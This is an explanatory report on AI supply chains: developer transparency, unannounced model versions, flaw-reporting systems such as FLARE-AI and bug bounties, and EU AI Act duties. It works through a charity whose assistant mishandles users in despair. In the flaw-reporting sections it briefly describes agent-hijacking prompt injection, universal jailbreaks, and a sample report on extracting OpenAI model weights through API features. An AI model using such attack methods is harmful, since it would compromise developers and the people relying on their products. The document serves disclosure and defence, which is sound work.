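| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| A list of the safety measures added in training | 8 |
| At least one of five basic facts about the training data, such as its size or languages | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
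| Evidence of how well the safety measures work | 3 |
| Risk tests that outsiders can repeat | 1 |
| Tests of the safety measures that outsiders can repeat | 0 |

From most of these developers, the engineer can learn what the model does well and what she may not do with it, but not how often its safety training fails. This makes it harder for her to switch to a model that responds better to despair, which is one of the few strong repairs open to her. To choose one from documents, she would need comparable risk results from several developers, but only four published any when they released their models.

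She also lacks the facts about training data that she would need for a more modest repair. If she knew that a model had learned from very little Welsh, she could send Welsh-speaking clients straight to a volunteer. She would not find this out by downloading an open-weight model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, and none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

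A buyer who can't learn such things from documents has to find them out by testing. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) makes this point about Stanford's latest AI Index, which found that models in 2025 were most often released as online services with limited access. At the charity, each fact the developer leaves out means more testing for one engineer.

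She does have some choice of supplier. The three highest scorers, IBM with 95, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, all sell mainly to businesses. According to Wan and colleagues, business customers may ask for more information because they take on the model's risks when they build on it. A small deployer benefits from larger deployers' questions if the supplier publishes the answers.

### A different model behind the same name

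A product specifies a model by name each time it sends a message. If the model developer assigns that name to a new version, the product switches to it without any change to its own software. A system prompt that made the old version respond well to users in despair may have less effect on the new one. The deployer's engineer might then spend days looking for a mistake in her own work.

More than the weights can change. A host may compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and Wan and colleagues now check whether developers disclose this for their main sales channels. Adding a classifier in front of the model can also change a product's behaviour, as happened when Anthropic restored Fable 5.

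All 13 developers publish a change log, which helps deployers who read it if the entries are specific enough. But at least six, including Amazon, Meta, Mistral and xAI, disclose no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues warn that deployers may then struggle to confirm they are using the right version. The best protection is a version name that always refers to the same model, with a published retirement date, so that the deployer can test the replacement before moving to it.

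Without such a name, the engineer has to watch for changes herself. Suppose her new system prompt cut the dangerous reply to 2% of runs, and an unannounced version raises it to 10%. If she runs the conversation 20 times a week and sets her alarm at three failures, she has about a one-in-three chance of noticing in the first week. If she runs it 100 times a week and sets the alarm at six failures, her chance rises to 94%, and she gets a false alarm in about 1.5% of the weeks when nothing has changed.

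A hundred short conversations cost little, but they cover only one finding. To watch 200 kinds of conversation this way, each week she would have to score 20,000 replies and investigate about three false alarms. Interviewees also told Gao and colleagues that clients' questions change over time, so an old set of test conversations gradually stops resembling real use.

### Each company sees its own part

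Even with good documentation from the developer, the engineer would know about only one part of the product. Neumann and Singh argue that each party in an AI supply chain can usually see and control only the components it manages. A moderation service, for example, looks like a single component to the company that buys it, but it may contain a model, several filters and a queue for human reviewers, and the supplier can change any of them.

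The charity may be unable to trace a failure by testing the parts one at a time, as the bank did. If it bought its assistant as a ready-made chat service, the vendor wrote part of the system prompt and chose the filters, and may keep both secret. The engineer can see that the assistant fails but can't tell which company to ask for a repair. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, AI supply chains also have few of the records that would help her find the company that can fix the failure.

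Open weights let the engineer examine the model, but Neumann and Singh note that the software around it may still be a black box. Their argument rests on reasoning and an invented example, so it does not show how often hidden components cause failures. Their point about visibility is still hard to dispute, and it applies most to a deployer that has bought nearly every part of its product.

### Where engineers draw the limits of their job

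Dividing an AI product into components also affects which questions people ask. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and universities about guidelines for responsible AI. The engineers often felt that the questions in these guidelines were outside their power, ability or responsibility.

Widder and Nafus attribute this largely to modularity, the practice of building software from standard parts. An engineer who uses a part needs to know how to connect it, but not how it works. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they explain that this makes it harder to answer questions about earlier stages, such as whether a dataset is biased, and later ones, such as how people might misuse the product. People who can't answer such questions find it harder to feel responsible for the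 problems involved.

An engineer at the developer who improves the model's conversation may regard debt advice as the customer's responsibility, while the charity's engineer may regard the model's response to despair as the developer's, since she bought a finished part. Both are following the habits of modularity, in which people work on separate parts of a system without having to handle the rest. These habits make large software projects possible, and without them a charity with one engineer could not have built an assistant.

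The 27 interviews are better at explaining an attitude than at measuring how common it is, and they took place before chatbots built on rented models became widespread. A later study by Gao and colleagues found partly similar results. Its respondents rated nearly every safety concern as very important, but eight of the 18 interviewees still left some of the work to the model's supplier. Ruster's literature review, *Responsible AI Practices*, lists modularity among four common barriers to responsible practice and counts a lack of power to act as a separate one, which an engineer can face even when she accepts that a problem is hers.

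### The developers' side

Developers have security, commercial and legal reasons for withholding details. Neumann and Singh acknowledge that publishing a system prompt's safety instructions could help attackers write jailbreaks to defeat them, and suggest disclosing them selectively. Wan and colleagues write that companies treat their computing resources as a competitive advantage, that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data, and that published risk results could encourage lawsuits from customers who suffer harm.

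These pressures don't fully explain why developers disclose so little, because companies under similar pressures disclose very different amounts. IBM earned every point for describing the data, computing power and other resources behind its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. IBM may have less to lose by disclosing, since it put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at only about $10 million. But safety test results reveal much less about how to build a rival model than a description of the training data would, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the results the charity needs most.

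Developers lack information too. IBM and Writer, two of the most open companies, say they are missing information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. A developer that doesn't know its model is advising people in debt has little reason to test it for that use. If it read the conversations to find out, the charity's clients might reasonably object.

Developers do offer practical help. Wan and colleagues compare developers in 15 areas, and the average score was highest, at 75%, for guidance and safeguards for deployers. Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, received full marks in that area. Some of the help is free, including OpenAI's moderation tools and Meta's Llama Guard. The maker of the talking bear declined OpenAI's tools, while one of Gao's interviewees used Llama Guard to check a model's output. But an engineer still has to spend time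 connecting and testing a free filter.

### What better documentation would cure

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why a company that uses an AI system may not know about a risk. The supplier may know about the risk but not disclose it, most likely for commercial reasons. The supplier may not realise that it has created the risk. Or the risk may come from a combination of parts and appear only when the system is in use. A duty to publish known flaws addresses the first problem, but suppliers can't publish flaws that nobody has discovered.

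The shortages block different repairs at the charity:

| What the charity lacks | Repair that this blocks | Would better documentation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | Adding a workaround before a client is harmed | Yes, if the developer knows of the flaw |
| Details of safety tests | Switching to a model that handles despair better | Yes, if several developers publish comparable results |
| Facts about training data | Limiting the assistant where the model learned little | Partly: thin data suggests a weakness but doesn't prove it |
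| Notice of new versions | Keeping an earlier repair working | Partly: somebody still has to repeat the tests |
| Test conversations | Checking that a repair works | Only if the developer publishes the tests themselves |
| Staff | Passing clients in distress to a person | No |
| Money | Running a second model as a filter, or hiring testers | No |
| Bargaining power | Getting the developer to retrain the model by a fixed date | No |

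The last row shows the limits of transparency most clearly. Every developer in the index publishes its terms of use, so the charity can read the whole contract. However, it is too small a customer to get any of the terms changed.

More documents can add to the burden. Gao and colleagues describe engineers who struggle to keep up with existing research and rules. They propose a checklist of specific actions for each stage of development, and an automated assessment that would certify products at one of several levels. A checklist would help the charity's engineer decide what to do first. Her clients could learn something about the assistant from a certificate, but it would be only as reliable as the tests used to award it.

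The most useful documentation for her would include tests she could run herself. A developer could publish 200 conversations about debt, illness and bereavement, along with the software that scores the replies and the model's own scores. She could run them through her finished assistant in an afternoon and repeat them whenever the version changed. She would still need to add cases from her own clients, but much of the work of writing tests would be done. The developer would also have to keep some conversations private for its own checks, because a model trained on the published ones could pass them without having improved. Outsiders can't currently check for this because none of the 13 developers adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests.

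## Reporting a flaw to those who can fix it

The charity's engineer has saved a conversation in which the assistant gives a despairing client cheerful advice about life insurance. She can't retrain the model, so she has to report the failure to someone who can. Security researchers and software companies have had a routine for reporting flaws in software for about thirty years, and several groups are now trying to adapt it to AI.

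### Coordinated disclosure in software

In *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, a person who finds a security hole tells the vendor first and gives it time to repair the hole before telling the public. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, describe the institutions that support this practice. A typical case runs as follows:

1. A researcher reports the hole privately to the vendor. If several vendors share it, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all.
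2. The vendor reproduces the problem and writes a patch, while the researcher keeps it secret.
3. An authorised organisation gives the hole a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Related standards name the affected products, classify the weakness and score its severity.
4. The vendor releases the patch, and companies that run the software look up whether they need it.

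The catalogue lets a company learn about a flaw in its software without knowing the researcher or having a special relationship with the vendor. The charity has no such catalogue for the model it rents.

### Why AI flaws fit this routine badly

An attacker who takes the right steps can usually exploit a security hole every time. A model, however, may give a dangerous reply once and a good one the next time, and people expect it to make some mistakes. In Cattell and colleagues' example of a spam filter, a report that the filter missed one email is nearly useless, but a report of an easy way to get any email past it is valuable. Some outputs, though, are unacceptable even once.

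Between these extremes, a reporter needs statistics. Suppose the developer claims that in any conversation about despair, its model gives a dangerous reply at most 2% of the time. The engineer runs her conversation 50 times and gets four such replies. If the claim were true, a result at least this bad would occur less than 2% of the time, so she has good evidence against it. But if she had run 20 different conversations 50 times each and reported only the worst, chance alone could produce such a result about 30% of the time. Cattell and colleagues worry both that a misleading report can damage trust in a sound system and that a vendor can dismiss a valid report by claiming the system is within its normal error rate.

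Another difficulty is that a vulnerability, as the CVE system defines it, must harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The reply about life insurance reveals no secrets, alters no data and leaves the service running. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose the broader term *flaw*, meaning unexpected behaviour outside the model's intended purpose and scope. Developers would have to write down that purpose and scope in detail, and an independent panel would settle disputes. The scope could also grow to include common uses that the developer had not foreseen, such as debt advice.

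Some security specialists see less need for new categories. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) summarises their view that the result matters more than the mechanism. On this view, if a command leaks private data, it doesn't matter whether the attacker tricked a database or a language model. This rule is sensible for leaks, but it doesn't help with the charity's finding, which involves no attacker and no leak.

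A software vendor can often fix a flaw by correcting a few lines of code, while a model developer may have to retrain the model or redefine its purpose. Model versions can also change without notice, so if an engineer can't reproduce a bad reply a month later, she may not know whether the developer fixed the flaw or it just didn't appear in her tests.

The same attack often works on several companies' models. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks people who find such a vulnerability to send a separate report to each affected organisation. Reporting to every company may still bring little response. Piao and colleagues recall that when researchers told several companies about an attack that used imperceptible changes to text, most of the model providers did not fix it at the time.

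In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring and Householder (2021) of CERT/CC found no clear line of communication between the academics who studied flaws in machine learning and the people who ran the affected systems. They imagined giving the flaws CVE numbers and thought this might help create one.

### A survey of twelve reporting systems

A 2024 workshop brought together people who wanted outsiders to have a larger role in testing AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes and better infrastructure for sharing findings. The workshop led to the paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (March 2025), and some of the same researchers then built a reporting system called FLARE-AI.

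In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases of AI failures. Only three let people report anonymously, and nine had a way to make reports public. Eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations, but the researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

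The forms also vary greatly in length. The table shows seven of the 12, with FLARE-AI for comparison.

| Form | Systems it covers | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic's security form | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI reward programme | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 |
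| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | Any | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 |

Reporting a flaw separately to OpenAI, CERT/CC, the AI Incident Database and MITRE ATLAS requires filling in at least 39 fields, many of them for the same information.

From this survey and their interviews, Longpre and colleagues identify five problems:

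- **Finding the right channel:** Many AI researchers didn't know about the existing forms, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic.
- **Unclear scope:** Each organisation accepts different kinds of flaws and sorts them into different categories.
- **Missing details:** Most forms ask for the model's name but have no standard fields for the version, the mode or the product through which the reporter used it.
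- **Little coordination:** The reporter usually has to tell each affected company.
- **Illegal material:** Few systems tell people how to report a model that produces sexual images of children, although merely keeping the evidence may be a crime.

The missing details matter most when one company builds on another's model. Anthropic, for example, needs to know whether a report about "Claude" concerns its own website, its API or another company's product. If the failure appears only with the deployer's instructions and documents, staff who lack this information may test the model alone, see no failure and close the report.

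Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations on the design of a form for reporting flaws. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for companies the researchers classed as AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Others came from security agencies, incident databases and bug bounty platforms. Deployers were not a separate group, so the design may reflect their needs less well. Experts who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted more detail.

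### One report for several recipients

FLARE-AI's form has eight steps. The first has three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual material involving children. If the answer to the third is yes, the form stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine the type of report and which questions follow.

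| | No harm yet | Harm has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious use | Hazard | Real-world incident |
| Malicious use possible | Vulnerability | Security incident |

The charity's finding is a hazard, because a volunteer noticed it before anyone was harmed and an attacker would gain nothing from it. So the engineer doesn't have to answer questions about an attacker's methods.

In the second step, she enters the affected system and, if she wishes, her contact details. She also enters what kind of harm the flaw could cause, who could suffer it and how serious it is for one person and for society. She describes the conversation, explains how to reproduce the flaw and can attach evidence. The form shows the chosen developer's policies so that she can point out a possible breach, and includes a field for whether she plans to publish the flaw. Most fields are optional.

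In the last step, she can download the report or choose who receives it. The software suggests recipients based on her answers. If she has named a model, for example, it suggests the developer, relevant security organisations and incident databases. It sends the report by email or directly to a recipient's software, in a standard format that computers can sort. FLARE-AI does not keep a central copy, which protects the reporter's privacy and avoids creating a store of unrepaired flaws that attackers could steal.

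This system depends on the user knowing which model is involved. If the charity had bought a ready-made chat service whose vendor kept the model secret, the engineer could select "unknown", but the software could not suggest a developer.

CERT/CC could help with that problem. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC staff will review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build on their products. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes. Deployers would then get the kind of warning they get about ordinary software, at least for flaws that CERT/CC decides to handle.

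### What the developers of FLARE-AI have tested

Security researchers used early versions of FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which the team corrected. Their testing is reasonable evidence that an expert can complete the form, but it doesn't show that a volunteer at a charity could, or that anyone would fix a flaw sooner.

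Longpre and colleagues leave for later research whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports, helps recipients sort them faster or improves coordination. They also leave for later the work of extending FLARE-AI to flaws that spread between companies through fine-tuning or a rented model.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced the public version on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. It was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. The team was still working on delivery to the rest.

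Easier reporting could create a new bottleneck. If 500 people each send the same jailbreak to ten recipients, those recipients have 5,000 reports to sort between them. Researchers who tested the form raised this concern and suggested software that recognises similar reports even when the wording differs. Large developers can probably build such a tool, but small ones may have to read every report.

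A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would direct NIST, the national standards institute, to create a reporting programme. The bill also supports common definitions and a national database, according to a summary by the House Science Committee. The programme would be voluntary, so reporting a flaw would not entitle the charity to a repair.

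### From a report to a change

The *FLARE-AI* paper includes a sample report about an attack on ada and babbage, two OpenAI models. The attacker used two features of OpenAI's paid service, one that showed the probabilities of possible next words and one that let customers raise or lower them. The attacker compared the results of many requests to calculate the weights in each model's last layer, which OpenAI meant to keep secret.

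The sample report describes the method, rates the severity as high, lists OpenAI and a public flaw database as recipients, and includes a plan to disclose the flaw within 30 days. It doesn't record a repair, but the method suggests that OpenAI could fix the flaw by restricting the combination of features, without retraining anything. Deployers who relied on both features would then have to change their products.

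In a public trial at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024, hundreds of people looked for flaws in OLMo, an unusually open language model, and in WildGuard, the guard model mentioned earlier. They received documents describing the models' purpose and limits, submitted statistical evidence, and could take disputes to an independent panel.

During the event, the organisers changed the documentation to exclude legal advice, a use that had led to two cases in the AI Incident Database. In *To Err is AI* (2024), their account of the event, they say they expect the reports to improve the next versions of both models.

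A deployer that reads the new documentation learns not to build a legal adviser on the model. But the change does not improve the model's answers, and a company that has already built such a product has to find another model or accept the risk. The change also affects future reports. If the definition of a flaw depends on the model's documented purpose, a developer can reclassify a flaw as an unsupported use by editing the documentation. Cattell and colleagues' proposal to bring common uses into scope would limit this, because a developer could not exclude legal advice so easily if many people were known to use the model for it.

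Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 was a stronger fix, but it followed a report from Anthropic's business partner Amazon and an order from the US government. A charity that reports a flaw cannot expect the same attention from a developer.

### What the developers' own channels accept

Piao and colleagues examined 264 companies whose products rely substantially on AI. Of these, 40% had a bug bounty, 16% had a formal programme that did not pay, and 36% had no reporting channel. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their rules.

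The policies that listed specific flaws accepted reports of some much more often than others. All nine policies that listed unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it, and 10 of 14 accepted reports of prompt injection. Only 3 of 11 accepted reports of jailbreaks, and 1 of 7 accepted reports of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Companies explained that some of this behaviour was expected, had no measurable effect on security or could not be fixed directly. Yet Piao and colleagues found that most publicly reported incidents concerned unsafe content, which these policies often exclude.

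Three of the largest developers divide reports as follows:

| Developer | Security reports | Safety reports | Other content problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security bounty | Bounty for hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets and evasion of account controls | A public form for reporting content |
| Anthropic | Bounty for infrastructure and code | Bounty for universal jailbreaks; a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Email |
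| Google | Reward programme for AI products | The same programme covers some forms of abuse | Separate reporting channels |

OpenAI (2026) introduced its safety bounty on 25 March. To qualify, a prompt injection must hijack a user's agent at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to verify, but it excludes attacks that could still do considerable damage. An injection that works 10% of the time would hijack about 100 agents if an attacker sent it to 1,000.

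OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the public programme, though it sometimes runs private rounds on subjects such as biological weapons. It may also reward other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific, practical remedy. The flaw the charity found does lead directly to user harm, but the remedy "train the model to notice despair" may be too vague to qualify.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* looks for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably produce forbidden answers to almost any request. In an earlier round, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for one. Anthropic's security bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but the company invites people to report them by email. The charity would therefore email its finding, and Anthropic mentions no reward for such reports.

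SecurityWeek reports that Google excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues from its AI reward programme because it considers bounties unsuitable for content problems. The exclusion seems narrower than that, since Longpre and colleagues found that three of Google's four categories of prompt attack were eligible. Google probably treats an injection that steals data as a security flaw and one that only changes what the model writes as a content problem.

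Microsoft also runs an AI bounty, and Piao and colleagues count it among the nine companies that most actively encourage reports about AI. It publishes a separate severity scale for AI flaws. It had revised its AI rules more often than any other company in their sample, mainly to refine its criteria and rewards. Its rules cover inputs that cause a model to behave in a highly unexpected but repeatable way. The charity's finding would fit that description poorly because the bad reply appears in only some runs.

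Companies have good reason to keep most content problems out of bounties. A company can decide whether someone has read another customer's files, but it would have to argue over the tone of thousands of replies, and paying for each report would encourage people to submit trivial variations. However, staff may treat unpaid reports as less urgent. A developer could avoid this by publishing how many content reports it receives and how many lead to a change.

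### Legal protection for researchers

Testing a model for harmful behaviour can break its terms of service. A *safe harbour* is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow certain rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI, but in only 18% of the others.

Anthropic says in its bug bounty rules that it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its policy, but it keeps the final decision. Because the bounty excludes harmful content, someone who tests how the model responds to despair may be less sure of this protection. The developer's promise also doesn't necessarily bind a deployer, so a researcher who finds the flaw in a bank's chatbot may have the model developer's permission but not the bank's.

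Such gaps are common because most organisations that deploy chatbots are not AI companies. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of companies had no reporting channel, but they left out businesses that only put a chatbot on their website, so the figure does not cover the bank or the charity. An outsider who finds a flaw there may have to write to customer service.

### Reports from paying deployers

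A deployer has a contract with the developer or host and can often provide better evidence than an outsider. The charity's engineer can supply the system prompt, the model version and several failed runs. She can also repeat the conversation without the system prompt to check whether the model alone is at fault. She should remove clients' personal details before she sends anything, or use a conversation that a volunteer invented.

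Deployers and other users of Anthropic's paid service for software builders can report safety issues and jailbreaks by email, at the same address Anthropic gives users of its own chatbot. The charity probably has no other contact at Anthropic, although a large customer may.

Outside researchers and deployers also have different kinds of influence. A researcher can publish a flaw if the developer does nothing, and PIRG's report on the talking bear led to a suspension within a day. A deployer that publishes a flaw tells its customers that its own product is unsafe, so it is more likely to complain privately, or to switch models or add a filter without telling anyone. Each of these can protect its users while leaving other deployers unaware of the flaw.

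Outside researchers may get a clearer promise of a reply than deployers do. In 65% of the disclosure policies that mention AI, the company states how quickly it will respond. A deployer with enough bargaining power could ask for a similar deadline in its contract.

### Telling deployers about known flaws

Developers publish some warnings, such as the prompt injection results in Anthropic's system cards, but deployers have to find and interpret them. Private warnings to the customers who run an affected model would leave little public trace, so it is hard to know how often developers send them.

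Anthropic argued in an older proposal, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, that developers should tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them, so that both developers and deployers could test their models and act. This would help when several models share a flaw, provided the information also reaches the companies that build products on them.

The risk of a leak is a good reason to delay some warnings. If a developer tells 1,000 deployers about an unfixed jailbreak and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The developer could instead tell them which feature to switch off and withhold the details of the attack until it has a fix.

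This reason for secrecy hardly applies to a hazard like the charity's. Nobody can use the reply about life insurance to break into a system, and deployers need to know exactly what kind of conversation produces the flaw to protect their users. Once the developer has confirmed the flaw, it could send every customer an example, a list of affected versions and a suggested system prompt while it works on the model. Other charities could then start transferring clients in despair to a volunteer the same day, even if the retrained model takes months.

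## EU law on AI and on defective products

Reporting a flaw to the developer does not oblige it to fix the flaw. Two EU laws put more pressure on companies. The AI Act sets out what the makers and users of AI must do, and the revised Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product injures someone.

### Three roles in the AI Act

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a model becomes part of a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The *provider of a general-purpose model* is the model developer. The *provider of an AI system* develops the finished product, or has it developed, and brings it into use under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its work.

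In EU law, a company that builds a product on someone else's model is usually a system provider. It is also a deployer if it uses the product in its own business.

| Product | Model provider | System provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own assistant | Model developer | Bank | Bank |
| A ready-made chat service that the charity buys | Model developer | Vendor of the service | Charity |
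| A talking toy in a family's home | Model developer | Toymaker | None, because private use does not count |

Real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than these fixed roles, according to CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026). Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuners and integrators from model providers and deployers. The Act has no separate role for companies that fine-tune a model, and the Commission's one-third computation criterion keeps nearly all of them from becoming model providers.

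### Documents for companies that build on a model

*Article 53*, published by the European Commission, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to prepare two sets of documents. One is for regulators and covers training, testing and evaluation results. The other is for companies that intend to build the model into a system. The developer must keep this second set up to date, and it must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.

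The European Commission says developers must supply the second set without being asked. That set lists the model's intended tasks, the rules of use, technical specifications, instructions for integration, and information about where the data came from and how it was selected. Only the regulators' set explicitly includes test results, which the charity's engineer needed most.

A developer that knows its model misses signs of despair may still have to disclose this under Article 53, because a bank that doesn't know about the weakness hardly has a "good understanding" of the model's limitations. But that phrase is open to argument, and the article also protects trade secrets. Even on a generous reading, Article 53 would only require the developer to describe the flaw accurately, not to fix it.

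If the charity buys a ready-made service, it is only a deployer, so the documents go to the vendor. Developers of open-source models don't have to write either set of documents unless the model poses a systemic risk, so releasing Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 may have freed Meta from this duty too.

### Systemic risk and incident reports

Article 55 adds duties for the developers of the most capable models. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, they must test their models by attacking them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and protect the models against theft. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

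The Act defines a systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain. The failure the bank found could spread, because one model may give the same reply at hundreds of companies. But an older and weaker model could fail to detect a customer's despair just as easily, so the developer could plausibly argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and that Article 55 doesn't require it to retrain the model.

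Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission. A developer that doesn't follow it has to convince the Commission by other means. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part for models with systemic risk. The drafting chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to its obligations.

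The Code calls for developers to make it easier for downstream companies and users to report serious incidents, by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". Developers must also look for incidents in sources such as news reports, research papers and incident databases. The Code lists feedback forms, anonymous channels and bug bounties only as examples of ways to monitor a model after release. It expressly requires developers to include their own products in this monitoring, but not products that their customers build.

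Once a developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident, it has a fixed time to send a first report:

| What the incident caused | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

In the first report, the developer must state what it has done or intends to do. Until it has taken corrective measures, it must update the report at least every four weeks and add an analysis of the cause as information becomes available. This gives the developer a reason to fix the problem and close the case. The fix need not change the model, since the Code's examples of mitigations include filters, limited access and tools for other companies as well as further training.

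If a customer of the bank dies after receiving the reply about life insurance, the ten days begin when the developer learns that its model was involved. The AI Act doesn't oblige the bank to tell the developer, because the assistant isn't one of the high-risk systems for which the Act requires such reports. If the bank says nothing and no journalist writes about the case, the ten days may never begin.

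The tester's original finding isn't a serious incident, because no customer was harmed. Developers have to mention near misses only in a report about a real incident, and only if they notice a connected pattern. The Code's commitment on incidents also doesn't require developers to answer the company that reported a problem or warn their other customers.

### Stronger duties for high-risk systems

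The Act's high-risk uses include many decisions about jobs, education and essential services. They cover judging a person's creditworthiness, but not answering questions about mortgages. If the bank extends its assistant to score mortgage applicants, the assistant will need a risk management system, logs and human oversight once the high-risk rules apply.

Article 20 contains the Act's clearest duty to repair. If a system provider has reason to believe that its high-risk system does not comply with the Act, it must immediately correct, disable or withdraw the system. Here the bank is the provider, so it has this duty even if the cause is in a model that it cannot retrain.

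The bank can ask its supplier for help under Article 25. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The bank could ask for a named contact for findings, early access to new versions and a deadline for answers. But the article does not mention retraining, and a small company may get little more than a link to existing documents. The AI Office may publish voluntary template contract terms.

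The article exempts suppliers of open-source tools from this agreement, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. A bank that downloaded Muse Glimmer to score applicants would apparently need a written agreement with Meta, which may not know that the bank has the model. The Apache licence is in writing, but it doesn't oblige Meta to provide any assistance.

Article 25 also covers a customer that turns somebody else's finished system into a high-risk one. If the charity bought a general chat service and used it to assess people's creditworthiness, the charity would become the system provider. Under an amendment from July 2026, the vendor must then share technical documentation, access for testing and "known limitations and failure modes". This is close to what the charity's engineer wanted. However, the vendor doesn't have to share any of this if it has clearly specified that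 customers must not turn its service into a high-risk system, and a cautious vendor will say so in its standard terms.

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor high-risk systems. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use (European Commission, *Article 26*). They must report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first. The Commission says in its draft guidelines on incident reports, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), that reporting should make providers take responsibility and let authorities order timely corrections.

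If a second bank licensed the first bank's scoring system and found a fault, it would have to tell the first bank. Nothing in these articles expressly requires the first bank to pass the report on to the model developer. The first bank and the developer would have to put that duty in their written agreement, or the report might not reach the developer, the only company able to change the model's weights.

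### What applies now

The high-risk duties described in the last few paragraphs do not yet apply. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law took effect on 27 July. The Commission had proposed the delay because technical standards and other support for companies were late.

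| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers that release new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for national laws on liability for defective products, including software |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring |
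| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirm the new dates for high-risk systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* gives the same dates for deployers' duties.

The Commission can now fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A company that builds on the model can complain to the AI Office that the developer has broken its duties. The bank could complain if the developer failed to give it proper documentation, but a dangerous reply from the model is not by itself a breach.

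By early October 2026 these powers were two months old, which is a short time for a full investigation. It is still unclear how much detail the Commission will demand in the documents for downstream companies.

No deployer has to follow the reporting procedure in Article 26 until December 2027, and deployers of assistants that only answer questions will not have to follow it after that either. When the Commission prepared the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. A chatbot must, however, tell people that they are talking to a machine, which the bank can do with one line above the chat window.

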